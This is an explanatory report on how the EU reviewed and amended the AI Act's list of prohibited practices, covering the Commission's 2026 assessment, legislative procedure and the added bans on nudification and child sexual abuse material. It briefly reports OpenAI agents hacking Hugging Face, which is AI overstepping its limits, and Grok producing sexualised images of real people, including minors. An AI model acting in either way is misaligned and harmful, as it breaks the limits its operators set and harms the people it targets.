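Most of the Member States present saw no need to change Article 5, and nine confirmed this in writing. Their main reason was lack of experience. National authorities could not yet enforce the prohibitions, and many countries had not finished choosing those authorities, so there were few cases to learn from. The governments preferred to return to the question once the prohibitions had been in use for longer, and did not claim that the list was complete.

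The public consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and received 547 responses. It mainly concerned the rules for high-risk systems, with a few questions about whether to amend the two lists. Organisations sent 409 of the responses, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil society groups. The other 138 came from individuals, many of whom worked for AI providers, in academia or as independent experts.

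Slightly more than 10% of respondents, or roughly 55 to 60, asked for new prohibitions. The European Commission says a "significant number" considered the list sufficient, but it includes everyone who left the question blank in this group. A company that commented only on paperwork for high-risk systems would therefore count as satisfied with Article 5. The Commission does not say how many respondents answered the question, so support for new prohibitions among those who did could be much higher than 10%. Most respondents also did not ask the Commission to remove any existing prohibition, though many of them presumably did not address that question at all.

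Some of the proposed bans failed because the Commission did not consider the practices serious enough at the current stage of AI development. These bans would have covered AI used to manage migration, cloned voices in consumer products and AI-generated personas that spread political messages. The Commission took into account the incidents recorded in databases, so a lack of recorded harm could count against a proposal from the public, even if the proposal was about a harm that had not happened yet.

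### How the Commission sorted 3,791 incidents

The incident analysis relied mainly on the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which uses AI to collect reports of harm and near-harm from public sources, chiefly the news media. The Commission sorted all 3,791 incidents reported between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025 by how the AI Act might apply to them.

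Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. Many of these were privacy violations or copyright disputes, and others concerned military AI, which the Act does not regulate. About 10% involved AI in regulated products, mostly medical devices and self-driving vehicles. Some concerned deepfakes without proper labels, which the Act's transparency rules cover. The Commission put incidents with only a hypothetical risk in a separate category and did not analyse them further.

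About 30% of the incidents, or some 1,100, received a closer look. Two thirds of these were relevant to Article 5, meaning they seemed to involve a prohibited practice or resembled one closely enough to justify an assessment. The remaining third concerned the areas in Annex III.

Article 5 already covered some of the incidents relevant to it, including cases of live facial recognition and of emotion recognition at work. For other incidents, the summaries were too short for the Commission to tell whether Article 5 applied. But a considerable number involved harmful practices that Article 5 did not clearly cover, and the Commission identified two concerns from these, sexual deepfakes and fraud.

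The Commission concluded that points (a) and (b) do not prohibit AI that makes sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, because both points require the system to distort someone's behaviour. A person who uploads a colleague's photograph to a nudification app seriously harms the colleague, but the app has not manipulated the colleague into doing anything.

Fraud fits the existing wording better, because the victim of a scam does act on a deception. Point (a) may apply if a criminal clones a daughter's voice and persuades her father to transfer money, provided the financial harm is significant and there is a plausible causal link between the AI system and the loss. The Commission wants to see how national authorities interpret "significant" before deciding whether the prohibition is adequate.

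These figures are rough. The Commission acknowledges that the databases are incomplete and partly unverified, and that many of the incidents happened outside Europe. It used phrases like "a considerable number" because the summaries did not support exact proportions. A database built from news reports also overrepresents harms that journalists notice, such as a deepfake of a celebrity, compared with those that companies keep to themselves.

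### Hypothetical dangers and malware

The exclusion of hypothetical incidents matters most for frontier AI. Suppose a government laboratory finds that a new model can write software that could disable a power grid. The developer has not released the model, and nobody has used it in an attack. If the finding had appeared in the OECD's monitor, the Commission would probably have classified it as hypothetical and not examined it further.

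The Commission had some reason to ask for proof of harm, since news about AI includes much speculation and a prohibition is the Act's most drastic measure. It also limited its analysis to damage that an incident had caused or was "reasonably likely" to cause, which leaves room for near misses. But waiting for incidents is poorly suited to dangers that could be very large the first time they materialise. Article 112(10) mentions developments in technology as well as the effects of AI, so the Commission could have treated evidence from testing as a separate category.

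The incident data also stopped at the end of May 2025, a year before the Commission published its findings. Some dangers that were largely hypothetical then have since caused incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Commission had asked the developers OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Virkkunen had also warned that incidents like the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's own agents were likely to recur. The Commission could not dismiss such an attack as hypothetical in a later assessment, but it would still have to decide whether the attack amounted to a "practice".

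One Member State, which the European Commission does not name, raised a danger close to frontier AI. It suggested considering a ban on AI systems meant for writing or spreading malware that could damage critical infrastructure, compromise databases or threaten fundamental rights. The Commission replied that EU legislation seemed to cover these risks sufficiently, but it flagged the issue for further monitoring.

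Its two examples of such legislation work quite differently from a product ban. The Cyber Solidarity Act helps European countries detect large cyberattacks and respond to them together. A 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires Member States to punish hacking. It also covers people who make or sell programs designed mainly for hacking, if they intend someone to commit an offence with them. Under these rules, someone who sells an AI system designed purely to write malware for criminals is probably already committing a crime, but a developer whose general-purpose model can also write excellent malware probably is not, because it designed the model for other purposes.

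The proposed ban would not have closed that gap either, because it covered only systems "intended" for malware. Like most of the existing entries, it was a ban on a use. A programming assistant capable of attacking a hospital's network would have stayed legal, since its provider sells it for ordinary programming.

The Commission's treatment of malware is hard to reconcile with its finding on child sexual abuse material. EU law already required Member States to punish people who produce such material, yet the Commission still saw a potential gap in the rules on AI systems. Differences in the evidence probably explain this. The incident database contained many reports of sexual deepfakes, whereas the concern about malware came from a single government's suggestion.

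### The conclusion and the watch list

In the review's conclusion, the European Commission noted a potential regulatory gap for AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate content. It did not propose an amendment. There was little need for one, because negotiators had already reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026 to ban these systems, according to digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), a summary on a Portuguese government website.

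For everything else, the Commission considered its assessment preliminary. It expects to evaluate Article 5 properly only after the prohibitions have applied for at least a year. They had applied for more than fifteen months when the assessment appeared, but the Commission had gathered most of its evidence in the first six months, and enforcement had still not begun.

The Commission kept several practices under observation. The table lists those with a bearing on Article 5.

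| Practice | Who raised it | Why the Commission did not call for a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition in other sensitive settings, such as migration | Several consultation respondents | No evidence that the high-risk rules protect people too little |
| Dark patterns and addictive design | Several consultation respondents | Points (a) and (b) cover the worst cases, and other EU laws may cover more |
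| Scams and financial fraud | Several consultation respondents, supported by incident reports | Points (a) and (b) may apply if the financial harm is significant |
| Malware | One Member State | Cybersecurity and criminal law seemed sufficient |
| AI companions and therapy chatbots | One Member State and several consultation respondents | Points (a) and (b) may cover the worst cases, and some chatbots fall under medical device law |

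In its answer on emotion recognition, the Commission asks for proof that the high-risk rules fail to protect people at borders. Those rules will not apply until December 2027, so until at least 2028 critics cannot show from experience that they are too weak.

The Commission found a similar problem with therapy chatbots, most of which do not fit any use in Annex III. It wants to see how the existing rules work before changing anything. Smith (2026), in *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, considers this the most revealing part of the assessment, because these products have already caused documented deaths in Europe. Smith summarises the overall result as "no amendments are needed yet", which is a fair description of the Commission's recommendation but leaves out the gap the Commission identified.

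The Commission's watch list for Article 5 covers few frontier risks. When enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models began in August 2026, the Commission said that developers of the most advanced models must address dangers including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Of these, only cyberattacks and manipulation have a counterpart on the watch list.

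The Commission encouraged national authorities to consider whether Article 5 deals adequately with "malicious and specific applications with a high potential for misuse". An autonomous hacking tool built on a general-purpose model might count as a "specific" application, though the model itself does not. Before its next assessment, the Commission intends to monitor the practices it has already flagged, as well as technological developments and emerging risks.

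### The second assessment

The second assessment is due in 2026, and the Commission has promised to publish it "once finalised". It does not appear to have come out by early December 2026, but the Commission could complete it that month and publish it in 2027 without breaking its promise. The first assessment came out about ten months after the public consultation ended.

Preparations may already be under way. According to Uuk, the Member States told the AI Board on 18 November about their experience with the prohibited practices. Two days earlier, the Commission had met the Advisory Forum, its group of outside experts and organisations advising on the Act. The Commission's account of that meeting, *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, describes a discussion of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The AI Office also suggested AI companions and AI agents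 as topics the Forum might advise on. Neither account mentions the yearly review, but Article 112 would allow the Commission to use what it heard at both meetings.

The Forum had no part in the Commission's first assessment, which was published in May 2026, a month before the Forum first met. The Commission will also have some experience of enforcement this time. Help Net Security reports that the AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. An assessment completed by the end of the year would cover only five months of enforcement, and less than one month of the two new prohibitions. The Commission is still working out how those two apply, and The Brussels Times reports that its draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

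## Who can propose a new prohibition, and what steps follow?

Article 5 can change only if the Commission puts a proposal before Parliament and the Council, whatever the second assessment finds. Article 17(2) of the Treaty on European Union allows the EU to adopt legislation only on a Commission proposal, unless the treaties provide otherwise. Parliament, governments and citizens can ask for a proposal, and expert bodies can advise the Commission, but none of them can start the procedure. Once a proposal exists, Parliament and the Council can add a prohibition that the Commission did not suggest.

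In a few fields, the treaties let others besides the Commission propose legislation. A quarter of the Member States, currently seven, can propose laws on criminal justice and police cooperation. Seven governments could therefore propose a directive making it a crime to sell AI tools for hacking, since computer crime is an area where the EU can define offences. They could not change Article 5 this way, because the AI Act rests on the EU's powers over the internal market and data protection, where only the Commission can propose laws.

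### Asking the Commission for a proposal

Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets Parliament, by a majority of all its members, ask the Commission for a proposal. That means 361 of the 720 MEPs, so abstentions and absences count against the request. If the Commission declines, the treaty only requires it to give its reasons.

A Framework Agreement between Parliament and the Commission adds deadlines. The version that the European Parliament (2026) approved in March 2026 requires the Commission to reply to Parliament's request within three months. The Commission should then submit a proposal within a year or include it in the next year's work programme. If it does not submit one, it must give Parliament detailed reasons and, where appropriate, an analysis of the alternatives. The agreement covers requests to amend existing laws, so Parliament could use it to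 ask for a new entry in Article 5. Parliament would have to explain why the EU should act, taking account of the expected burden and cost.

The Commission still decides whether to make a proposal, and Parliament has complained about the results. According to a summary in the European Parliament's database of legislative files, most of the requests Parliament adopted from 2011 onwards had led to no appropriate proposal by 2019, and the Commission had generally missed its deadlines. National governments were uneasy about the new agreement, and Article 225 was one of their main concerns. They stressed the need to respect the balance between the institutions, according to a note from the Council of the EU (2026).

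The Council can make a request more easily. It needs a simple majority under the European Union's *Article 241* (2016). That means 14 governments, regardless of population, according to the Council of the EU's *Simple majority*. The Commission must again give reasons if it declines, and a 2016 agreement on law-making commits it to reply within three months.

Citizens can use a European citizens' initiative to ask the Commission to propose a new prohibition. The organisers have twelve months to collect a million signatures, with a minimum number in at least seven Member States. If they succeed, the Commission meets them and Parliament holds a public hearing. Within six months, the Commission must publish its conclusions and explain what it will do, or why it will do nothing. The Court of Justice confirmed in 2019 that a successful initiative does not oblige the Commission to propose a law.

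The Reclaim Your Face campaign used this procedure in 2021 to ask for a ban on biometric mass surveillance, and collected fewer than 100,000 signatures. But its supporters also lobbied the legislators working on the AI Act, who did restrict live facial recognition. Campaigners don't need a million signatures to influence a bill that is already under negotiation.

### The advisory bodies

Article 66, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, allows the AI Board to issue opinions on the "potential need for possible revision of Article 5", either on its own initiative or at the Commission's request. The Board must take account of the evidence and the latest technology. An opinion does not bind the Commission, but it may matter politically because the Board's members represent the same governments that vote in the Council. If most of them supported a ban, the Commission would know that its proposal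 had a good chance there.

The Advisory Forum brings together companies, start-ups, civil society groups and academics. Its permanent members include the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Forum prepares opinions when the Board or the Commission requests them, and the Act does not provide for opinions on the Forum's own initiative. Without a request, members could still raise a new prohibition in the Forum's public annual report or lobby the Commission separately.

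The scientific panel, whose experts are independent of AI providers, can alert the AI Office to systemic risks from general-purpose models, help it develop ways of testing what models can do, and advise it on which models pose a systemic risk. The list of the panel's tasks doesn't mention Article 5, so the experts best placed to measure a dangerous capability have no stated role in deciding whether to ban it.

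The panel's findings could still reach the Commission's yearly review indirectly. Suppose the panel issues an alert that a new model can break into well-defended networks. The AI Board can give the Commission an opinion on the alert, and could use the same evidence in an opinion on Article 5. The Commission could also use the alert directly.

### Adding a ban to a proposal already on the table

Parliament or the Council can add a prohibition by amending a Commission proposal to change the AI Act, even if that proposal doesn't concern Article 5. This happened with the two bans on sexual material in 2026.

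Adding a ban by amending an open proposal also avoids two early checks. The Commission's impact assessment covers only what the Commission proposed, and Parliament and the Council assess their own major amendments only when they think it necessary. National parliaments have eight weeks to examine the Commission's draft, but no second period to examine a ban added later. This route is therefore faster, but legislators may vote without knowing what the ban would cost or which products it would cover.

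The amendment must be relevant to the proposal. Parliament's rules of procedure exclude amendments that do not directly relate to the text they would change. The committee chair applies this rule in committee, and the President of Parliament applies it in plenary, where all MEPs vote. The Council has accepted a similar limit on its own power, arguing in court that it can amend a proposal within the proposal's subject matter and objective.

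Legislators could clearly add a new AI prohibition to a general reform of the AI Act, but not to a bill on fisheries. When the link is less obvious, they can explain it in the recitals. The 2026 amendment aimed to simplify how the Act is implemented, and the European Parliament and Council wrote that its new prohibitions would clarify the obligations of providers and deployers, "thereby addressing implementation challenges". This link is loose, which suggests that the need for relevance will rarely stop a ban that both institutions want.

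The Commission can make an amendment harder to pass by opposing it. Under Article 293 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council can amend a Commission proposal only unanimously, except at certain stages such as conciliation. The Commission usually accepts the final compromise and alters its proposal to match, so a qualified majority is enough. If it refuses, a single government can block the ban by voting against it, though not by abstaining. The unanimity rule also applies when the ban comes from Parliament, because the Council has to approve Parliament's text.

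As a last resort, the Commission can withdraw the whole proposal. The leading case is *Council v Commission* (2015), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. In 2011 the Commission proposed a law that would let it approve each package of financial aid to countries outside the EU itself, so that the money would arrive sooner. Parliament and the Council agreed instead to keep passing a separate law for each package. The Commission warned them during the negotiations that it might withdraw the proposal, and withdrew it in May 2013. The Council, supported by ten governments, asked the Court to annul the withdrawal.

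The Court sided with the Commission, but held that its power to withdraw a proposal is not a general right of veto. The Commission may withdraw a proposal if an amendment would prevent the proposal from achieving its objectives and so remove its reason for existing. It must first consider why Parliament and the Council want the amendment. It must also give its reasons for withdrawing, and support them with convincing evidence or arguments if someone challenges the withdrawal.

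The legal scholar Peers (2015) thought the procedural conditions were very easy to meet, since the Commission only has to announce its intentions in a negotiating meeting or a Council working party. If Parliament has already adopted its first-reading position, the Framework Agreement now also requires the Commission to explain itself in detail beforehand, and the responsible commissioner to attend a committee meeting if MEPs ask.

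Most small additions would not justify withdrawal, because an amendment must defeat the proposal's purpose to do so. For example, a bill could still reduce paperwork for high-risk systems if it also banned emotion recognition in shops. The Commission would have a stronger argument against a ban that required every provider to test for dangerous capabilities before release, because it would add the kind of burden the bill was supposed to remove. But the Commission would lose the rest of its bill by withdrawing it, so threatening to withdraw may be more useful than doing so.

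### From proposal to first-reading agreement

If the Commission proposed adding shops to the ban on emotion recognition in point (f), the proposal would have to go through the same procedure as the AI Act did. The table gives the required majority and deadline at each stage. Parliament or the Council can extend the three-month deadlines by one month and the six-week deadlines by two weeks.

| Stage | Majority | Deadline |
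|---|---|---|
| Commission adopts the proposal | Majority of the commissioners | None |
| National parliaments object | One third of their votes to force a review | Eight weeks |
| Parliament, first reading | Majority of votes cast | None |
| Council, first reading | Qualified majority, or unanimity for changes the Commission opposes | None |
| Parliament, second reading | Majority of all MEPs to amend or reject the Council's text | Three months |
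| Council, second reading | Qualified majority, or unanimity for amendments the Commission opposes | Three months |
| Conciliation | Qualified majority of the Council's side and a majority of Parliament's side | Six weeks to convene, then six weeks to agree |
| Third reading | Majority of votes cast in Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council | Six weeks |

The Commission normally begins with an impact assessment if it expects a proposal to have significant effects. Under the Framework Agreement, the assessment must consider several scenarios, including doing nothing. If the proposal were to ban emotion recognition in shops, the assessment might compare the ban with the high-risk rules that already cover the technology, and officials might prefer to wait until those rules apply. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's assessments, can delay the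 proposal by giving a negative opinion. The Commission can also drop the proposed ban at this stage without a public vote.

Once the Commission adopts the proposal, it sends the text to Parliament, the Council and the national parliaments. The national parliaments can object that the proposal breaches the principle of subsidiarity because Member States could achieve its aim well enough on their own. A parliament might argue, for example, that each country can regulate its own shops. The Commission could reply that retail chains and software companies operate across borders.

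Each national parliament has two votes, making 54 in all. If objections reach 18 votes, a third of the total, the Commission must review the proposal, but it can keep the text unchanged. If objections reach a majority and the Commission still keeps the proposal, the European Parliament can end the procedure by a majority of votes cast, and the Council can do so with the votes of 55% of its members. Several advisory bodies may also comment, but their opinions do not bind the legislators. For the 2026 amendment, these bodies included the European Central Bank and the Committee of the Regions, which represents local and regional authorities.

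In Parliament, a committee appoints a rapporteur, the MEP who drafts its amendments and negotiates with the other political groups. For the AI Act, the committees on the internal market and on civil liberties shared this work. The rapporteur may have to narrow the shop ban to win enough votes, for example by exempting security staff or covering only large stores. The committee then votes on its report and on whether to open negotiations. The full Parliament votes on a decision to open negotiations only if at least a tenth of MEPs, or political groups of that size, request it.

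Meanwhile, officials from the 27 governments examine the text in a Council working party. Their ambassadors then agree a negotiating mandate, which must be able to win a qualified majority later, meaning at least 15 governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Four or more governments representing over 35% of the population can block the text, so a few large countries can stop a ban that most governments support.

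The rapporteur's team, the government holding the Council's rotating presidency and the Commission then meet behind closed doors to combine the two positions. These meetings are called trilogues, and the treaty does not mention them. The negotiators treat the bill as a package, so Parliament might give up the shop ban to get something it wants more, such as stricter duties for police. A ban that appears in only one of the two positions is easiest to trade away. The negotiators can also keep the ban but weaken its wording or postpone its start.

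If Parliament and the Council agree on a text, Parliament adopts it by a majority of votes cast and the Council approves the same wording, which completes the procedure. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *The EU law-making process* (2024), laws agreed at first reading between July 2019 and December 2022 took 13 months on average. The Commission can ask Parliament to move faster if unforeseen developments justify it, and Parliament votes on the request.

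Because the first reading has no deadline, opponents can also stop a proposed ban without voting it down if they can keep it off the agenda. Each new Commission reviews pending proposals and decides whether to keep or withdraw them, so an unfinished ban may not survive a change of Commission.

### When the first reading fails

If the Council does not accept Parliament's text, it adopts its own position and sends it to Parliament for a second reading. The rules then favour the Council's text, which becomes law if Parliament approves it or takes no decision in time. If the Council has deleted the shop ban, Parliament needs 361 votes to restore it, so a vote of 350 in favour and 200 against would fail. Parliament can also reject the Council's entire text with 361 votes, but that would end the procedure.

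Parliament's rules limit what it can add at second reading. MEPs can restore their earlier amendments, propose compromises, and respond to new parts of the Council's text or to new facts. They generally cannot introduce an unrelated prohibition for the first time, so supporters of a ban need to get it into the text at first reading.

If Parliament restores the shop ban, the Commission gives an opinion on the amendment. A negative opinion means the Council can accept the amendment only by unanimity. If the Council does not accept all of Parliament's amendments, the two institutions form a Conciliation Committee with equal numbers from each side. The Commission takes part and tries to bring the sides together, but its opposition no longer triggers the unanimity rule, and it can no longer withdraw the proposal. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) explains that at second and third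 reading the legislators formally work from their own positions rather than the Commission's text. A ban the Commission opposes can therefore pass in conciliation with a qualified majority in the Council.

If the committee agrees on a joint text, Parliament and the Council vote on it without amending it. If the committee does not agree on a text, or if either institution does not approve it in time, the whole bill fails, including the undisputed parts. Negotiators who need the other parts of the bill may therefore give up the ban to get the rest passed.

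Few bills reach third reading, which the Northern Ireland Assembly describes as an exception for very difficult files. One such file in 2026, on air passengers' rights, had a Conciliation Committee meeting planned for 2 June, according to Agence Europe. If Parliament and the Council used every extension, the stages after the Council's first reading could add more than a year.

### Publication and the start date

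After adoption, the Presidents of Parliament and the Council sign the law, and the EU publishes it in its Official Journal. The law enters into force on the date it specifies or, if it gives none, on the twentieth day after publication.

A prohibition can start to apply some time after it enters into force, which gives companies time to change or withdraw their products. The original prohibitions applied six months after the AI Act entered into force, and the two added in 2026 applied after a little over four months. Until the start date, supermarkets could keep reading customers' emotions where other laws allow it. Another amendment could postpone that date, as the 2026 amendment did for the high-risk rules.

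## How were the first two prohibitions added in 2026?

The first additions to Article 5 were part of a bill meant to lighten the AI Act. The Commission proposed the bill in November 2025, and it passed a little over seven months later, with the Council's final vote in June 2026. National governments and MEPs added the two prohibitions to the Commission's proposal after a scandal over images made by Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

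### A bill with no new prohibition

The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late, and many countries had not set up their authorities. The Commission proposed to postpone those rules and cut some of the paperwork around them. It did not propose changing the prohibitions. There was little pressure to change them, since most of the governments it had consulted in May 2025 for its first yearly review saw no need to amend Article 5.

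Around the turn of the year, users of X found that Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would turn photographs of real people, including minors, into sexualised images. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports thousands of nude images, while Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) says Grok contributed to millions of sexually explicit ones. The two may be counting different things, since not every sexualised image is nude. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, for example, reports that Grok's images showed Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. After an international outcry, X blocked Grok from undressing real people.

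Entrevue traces the popularity of tools for undressing people in photographs to 2017, and the incident reports in the Commission's first review already included many sexual deepfakes. In January, however, a general-purpose chatbot from a well-known company did the same thing for a mass audience. A ban on apps built for undressing people would not have covered the chatbot.

### How governments took up the idea

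The scandal did not change the bill at once. Parliament's first draft report, which Mondaq (2026) dates to 9 February, made only minor amendments to the Commission's text, according to Agence Europe's *Revision of AI Act*. Two days later, the governments' comments on the Council's first compromise text ran to 226 pages. The summary in Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* mentions sensitive data, the timetable, registration and staff training, but no new prohibition. On 13 February, Cyprus, which held the Council's rotating presidency, explained its second compromise text and listed no change to Article 5 (Council of the EU, *Explanatory note on the second Presidency compromise text*, 2026).

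By then Spain was pressing for a prohibition. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) compiles 21 governments' replies to that text, which were due by 26 February. Spain attached a draft prohibition, gave the Grok images as its reason and called the matter a red line. Spain could not have blocked the Council's position alone, but several other governments agreed with it.

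France sent its own draft and the fullest argument. It wrote that criminal law mostly acts after the event and does not stop anyone from marketing a system designed to produce child sexual abuse material. The Digital Services Act prohibits the spread of such material on large platforms but not its creation. France therefore saw a gap when the tool goes on sale, which is when Article 5 applies.

Ireland also supported a ban, but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. Belgium shared Spain's aim and wanted protection that took effect before harm occurred. But it would not accept a delay to the rest of the bill, and was waiting for the Council's Legal Service to analyse whether to include the ban. Slovenia backed Spain but warned against duplicating EU laws that already dealt with the problem. Commissioner Virkkunen gave a similar reason for doubting that a ban was needed.

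Finland opposed the addition because of timing. It argued that new prohibitions would complicate the negotiations and push the bill's adoption closer to August, even though companies and public bodies needed to know well in advance which rules would apply to them. Finland, Slovenia and Belgium did not defend the tools themselves, so the disagreement in the Council was about whether this bill was the right place for a ban and how to word it.

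The Council of the EU presidency's *Explanatory note on the third compromise text* (2026), dated 6 March, still lists no change to Article 5. By 13 March, when the Council adopted its negotiating mandate, it wanted a ban, according to EPRS (2026), Parliament's research service. The prohibition therefore seems to have entered the Council's text in the final week, after at least two rounds of drafting without it.

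### From the national drafts to the adopted text

Spain and France wanted to stop the same abuse, but their drafts would have covered different systems. The table compares both drafts with the text that became law.

| | Spain's draft | France's draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Realistic images, audio or video of an identifiable person in an intimate, sexual or otherwise private context | Sexually explicit content | Realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activities |
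| Consent | Explicit | Required, but not defined | Freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit |
| Child sexual abuse material | No separate entry | Separate entry | Separate entry |
| Systems | Any system that generates the material with the aim or effect of creating a false appearance | Systems designed to generate it | For providers, systems intended to generate it, and others where this is foreseeable and safeguards are inadequate |
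| Harm | Significant harm, actual or likely | Not required | Not required |

Spain modelled its draft on the ban on manipulation in Article 5, point (a), which also refers to an objective or effect and to significant harm. The draft would have covered Grok, because the effect alone was enough. It would also have covered much more than sexual images. For example, a fake photograph of a politician in a hospital bed shows a "private context", so an authority could have treated it as a breach if it was likely to damage the politician's reputation. But an authority would have had to show significant harm in every case, even where it seemed obvious.

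France's draft had no harm test, but it covered only systems "designed" to make the material. An app sold for undressing people would have met that description, but Grok probably would not have, since xAI designed it to answer all kinds of requests. In its comments, Ireland wanted the broadest rule, a ban on systems that "enable" the generation of such content. That could describe almost any capable image generator.

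The adopted text follows France's draft in leaving out the harm test and giving child sexual abuse material its own entry. Like Spain's draft, it can apply to a general-purpose product, but the provider can comply by installing adequate safeguards, a condition that neither national draft contained. The consent requirement became much more detailed, as seen in the wording of point (ba) quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

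The negotiators also dropped Spain's wording "private contexts". In recital 12, the European Parliament and Council explain that the ban on intimate material does not affect partially nude pictures that show no intimate parts or sexual activity. Although the scandal led to the ban, the images of Busch in a bikini, as UA.News describes them, would therefore probably not breach it.

### Parliament, the deal and the votes

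In Parliament, the ban's best-known supporters were Greens. UA.News, relaying reporting by Politico, credits the Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak with initiating it. Sergey Lagodinsky, another Green MEP, says in a statement quoted by Entrevue that the Commission lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the problem. He wanted to ban the technology behind the images rather than reprimand platforms.

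Mondaq dates Parliament's position to 18 March, five days after the Council's. Both institutions wanted a ban when the trilogues began, which protected it from being traded for something else in the bill. The law firm A&O Shearman expected a political agreement by the meeting planned for 28 April, but the negotiators did not reach one until 7 May, less than eight weeks after the Council adopted its mandate.

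The remaining steps were largely formal. On 13 May the governments' ambassadors confirmed the agreement, and the presidency could then promise Parliament that the Council would accept the text if MEPs adopted it unchanged, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026). Parliament adopted it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council followed on 29 June, as Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) records. The two presidents signed the regulation on 8 July, the Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

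Parliament's vote is a poor measure of support for the ban, because MEPs voted on the whole bill. The two MEPs who led the negotiations emphasised different parts of it in Parliament's press release on the vote. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right EPP group, spoke of "pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and cutting red tape, and mentioned the ban on child sexual abuse material only at the end. Michael McNamara, of the liberal Renew group, called the measure an outright ban on nudification apps and said he was proud that Parliament had fought for it.

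Some critics of the bill objected to parts unrelated to Article 5. The digital rights network EDRi complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that providers who classify their own systems as not high-risk will have to publish less information about them. An MEP who shared that view but wanted the ban could not vote for the ban without also voting for this change. Some of the 174 MEPs who abstained may have done so for this reason, although the figures alone cannot show it.

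### Why it went so quickly

The bill took about seven months, roughly half the recent average for laws agreed at first reading. The ban took even less time because its supporters added it partway through.

The bill moved quickly mainly because of the 2 August 2026 deadline. If the bill had not been in force by then, companies would have had to follow high-risk rules that the institutions had agreed to postpone. Stalling the bill to stop the ban would have put that postponement at risk too. Finland's objection shows that governments were aware of this, although Finland concluded instead that nothing extra should be added to the bill.

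Because an AI bill was already open for amendment, the ban's supporters also did not have to persuade the Commission to propose one. Given Virkkunen's doubts, the Commission could have declined. The bill's legal basis was Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (EPRS, 2026), the single-market provision on which the AI Act itself rests. The new prohibitions fitted that basis because the article allows rules on which products companies may sell.

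The victims were easy to identify, and some were politicians. Entrevue cites a study by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation that linked fifty MEPs to pornographic deepfakes. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, sued for damages over such images in 2024. Legislators could see the danger in images that already existed, so they did not need a forecast or a technical evaluation to understand it.

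They also did not have to decide whether the underlying conduct was wrong. EU law already required Member States to punish the production of child sexual abuse material, and a 2024 directive on violence against women covers people who make sexual deepfakes and publish them without consent. The new entries extended responsibility to the companies that supply the tools. This was a smaller political step than outlawing something that had been legal, and it left few people willing to defend the practice in public.

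The scandal and the existing criminal law explain why a ban had broad support. That support could have lasted for years without producing a law, and the ban probably passed in 2026 because of the open bill and its deadline.

### The part played by the yearly review

A reader of the amending regulation's preamble could conclude that the Commission reviewed the list, found a gap and prompted the legislature to act. In recital 10, the European Parliament and Council recall that Article 112(1) requires a review of Article 5, then write that technological and social developments since 2024, including the widespread use of systems that generate this material, make an amendment necessary.

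The Commission's first assessment came too late to shape the ban. It was published on 20 May 2026, 13 days after the negotiators reached their deal and a week after the ambassadors confirmed it. Parliament and the Council had not yet held their final votes, but reopening the agreed text would have endangered the August deadline. The assessment's incident data also stopped at the end of May 2025, about seven months before the Grok scandal. Spain's comments refer to Grok, and recital 10 cites the duty to review but none of the Commission's findings.

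The review may still have helped indirectly. The Commission had already written to Lagodinsky about sexual deepfakes in March, so negotiators could have learned what its officials thought without waiting for the report. The review clause also made it easier for supporters to present the additions as maintenance, rather than as a new burden in a bill meant to cut burdens, because the legislature had said in 2024 that it expected the list to need checking.

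On balance, legislators used the review clause to justify the bans but did not rely on the review itself for evidence. The agreement on the bans may even have influenced the review. Officials finishing the assessment in May knew that the three institutions had just agreed to ban these systems, so reporting that the list had no gap would have been awkward.

The episode also shows that the outcome of a review may matter little. The deal included a ban even though most governments had seen no need for a change in 2025 and the Commission had published no finding in favour of one by then.

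### Objections to using a simplification bill

Legislators added the ban partway through the legislative process, so no Commission impact assessment covered it. They had no official estimate of how many image generators would need new safeguards, what those would cost, or whether small developers could afford them. Ireland's call for careful drafting addressed part of this problem, since a hastily written ban could also apply to medical imaging or virtual fitting rooms.

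The European Parliament and Council reply to several of these concerns in the recitals. In recital 12 they name try-on apps and medical simulations as uses that stay legal if no intimate parts are exposed or the person consents. In recital 14 they accept that the bans interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but consider this proportionate. The ban on intimate material covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, and providers of systems not meant for the prohibited material need only take "reasonable and adequate" measures. This argument is a legal one and includes no figures on costs.

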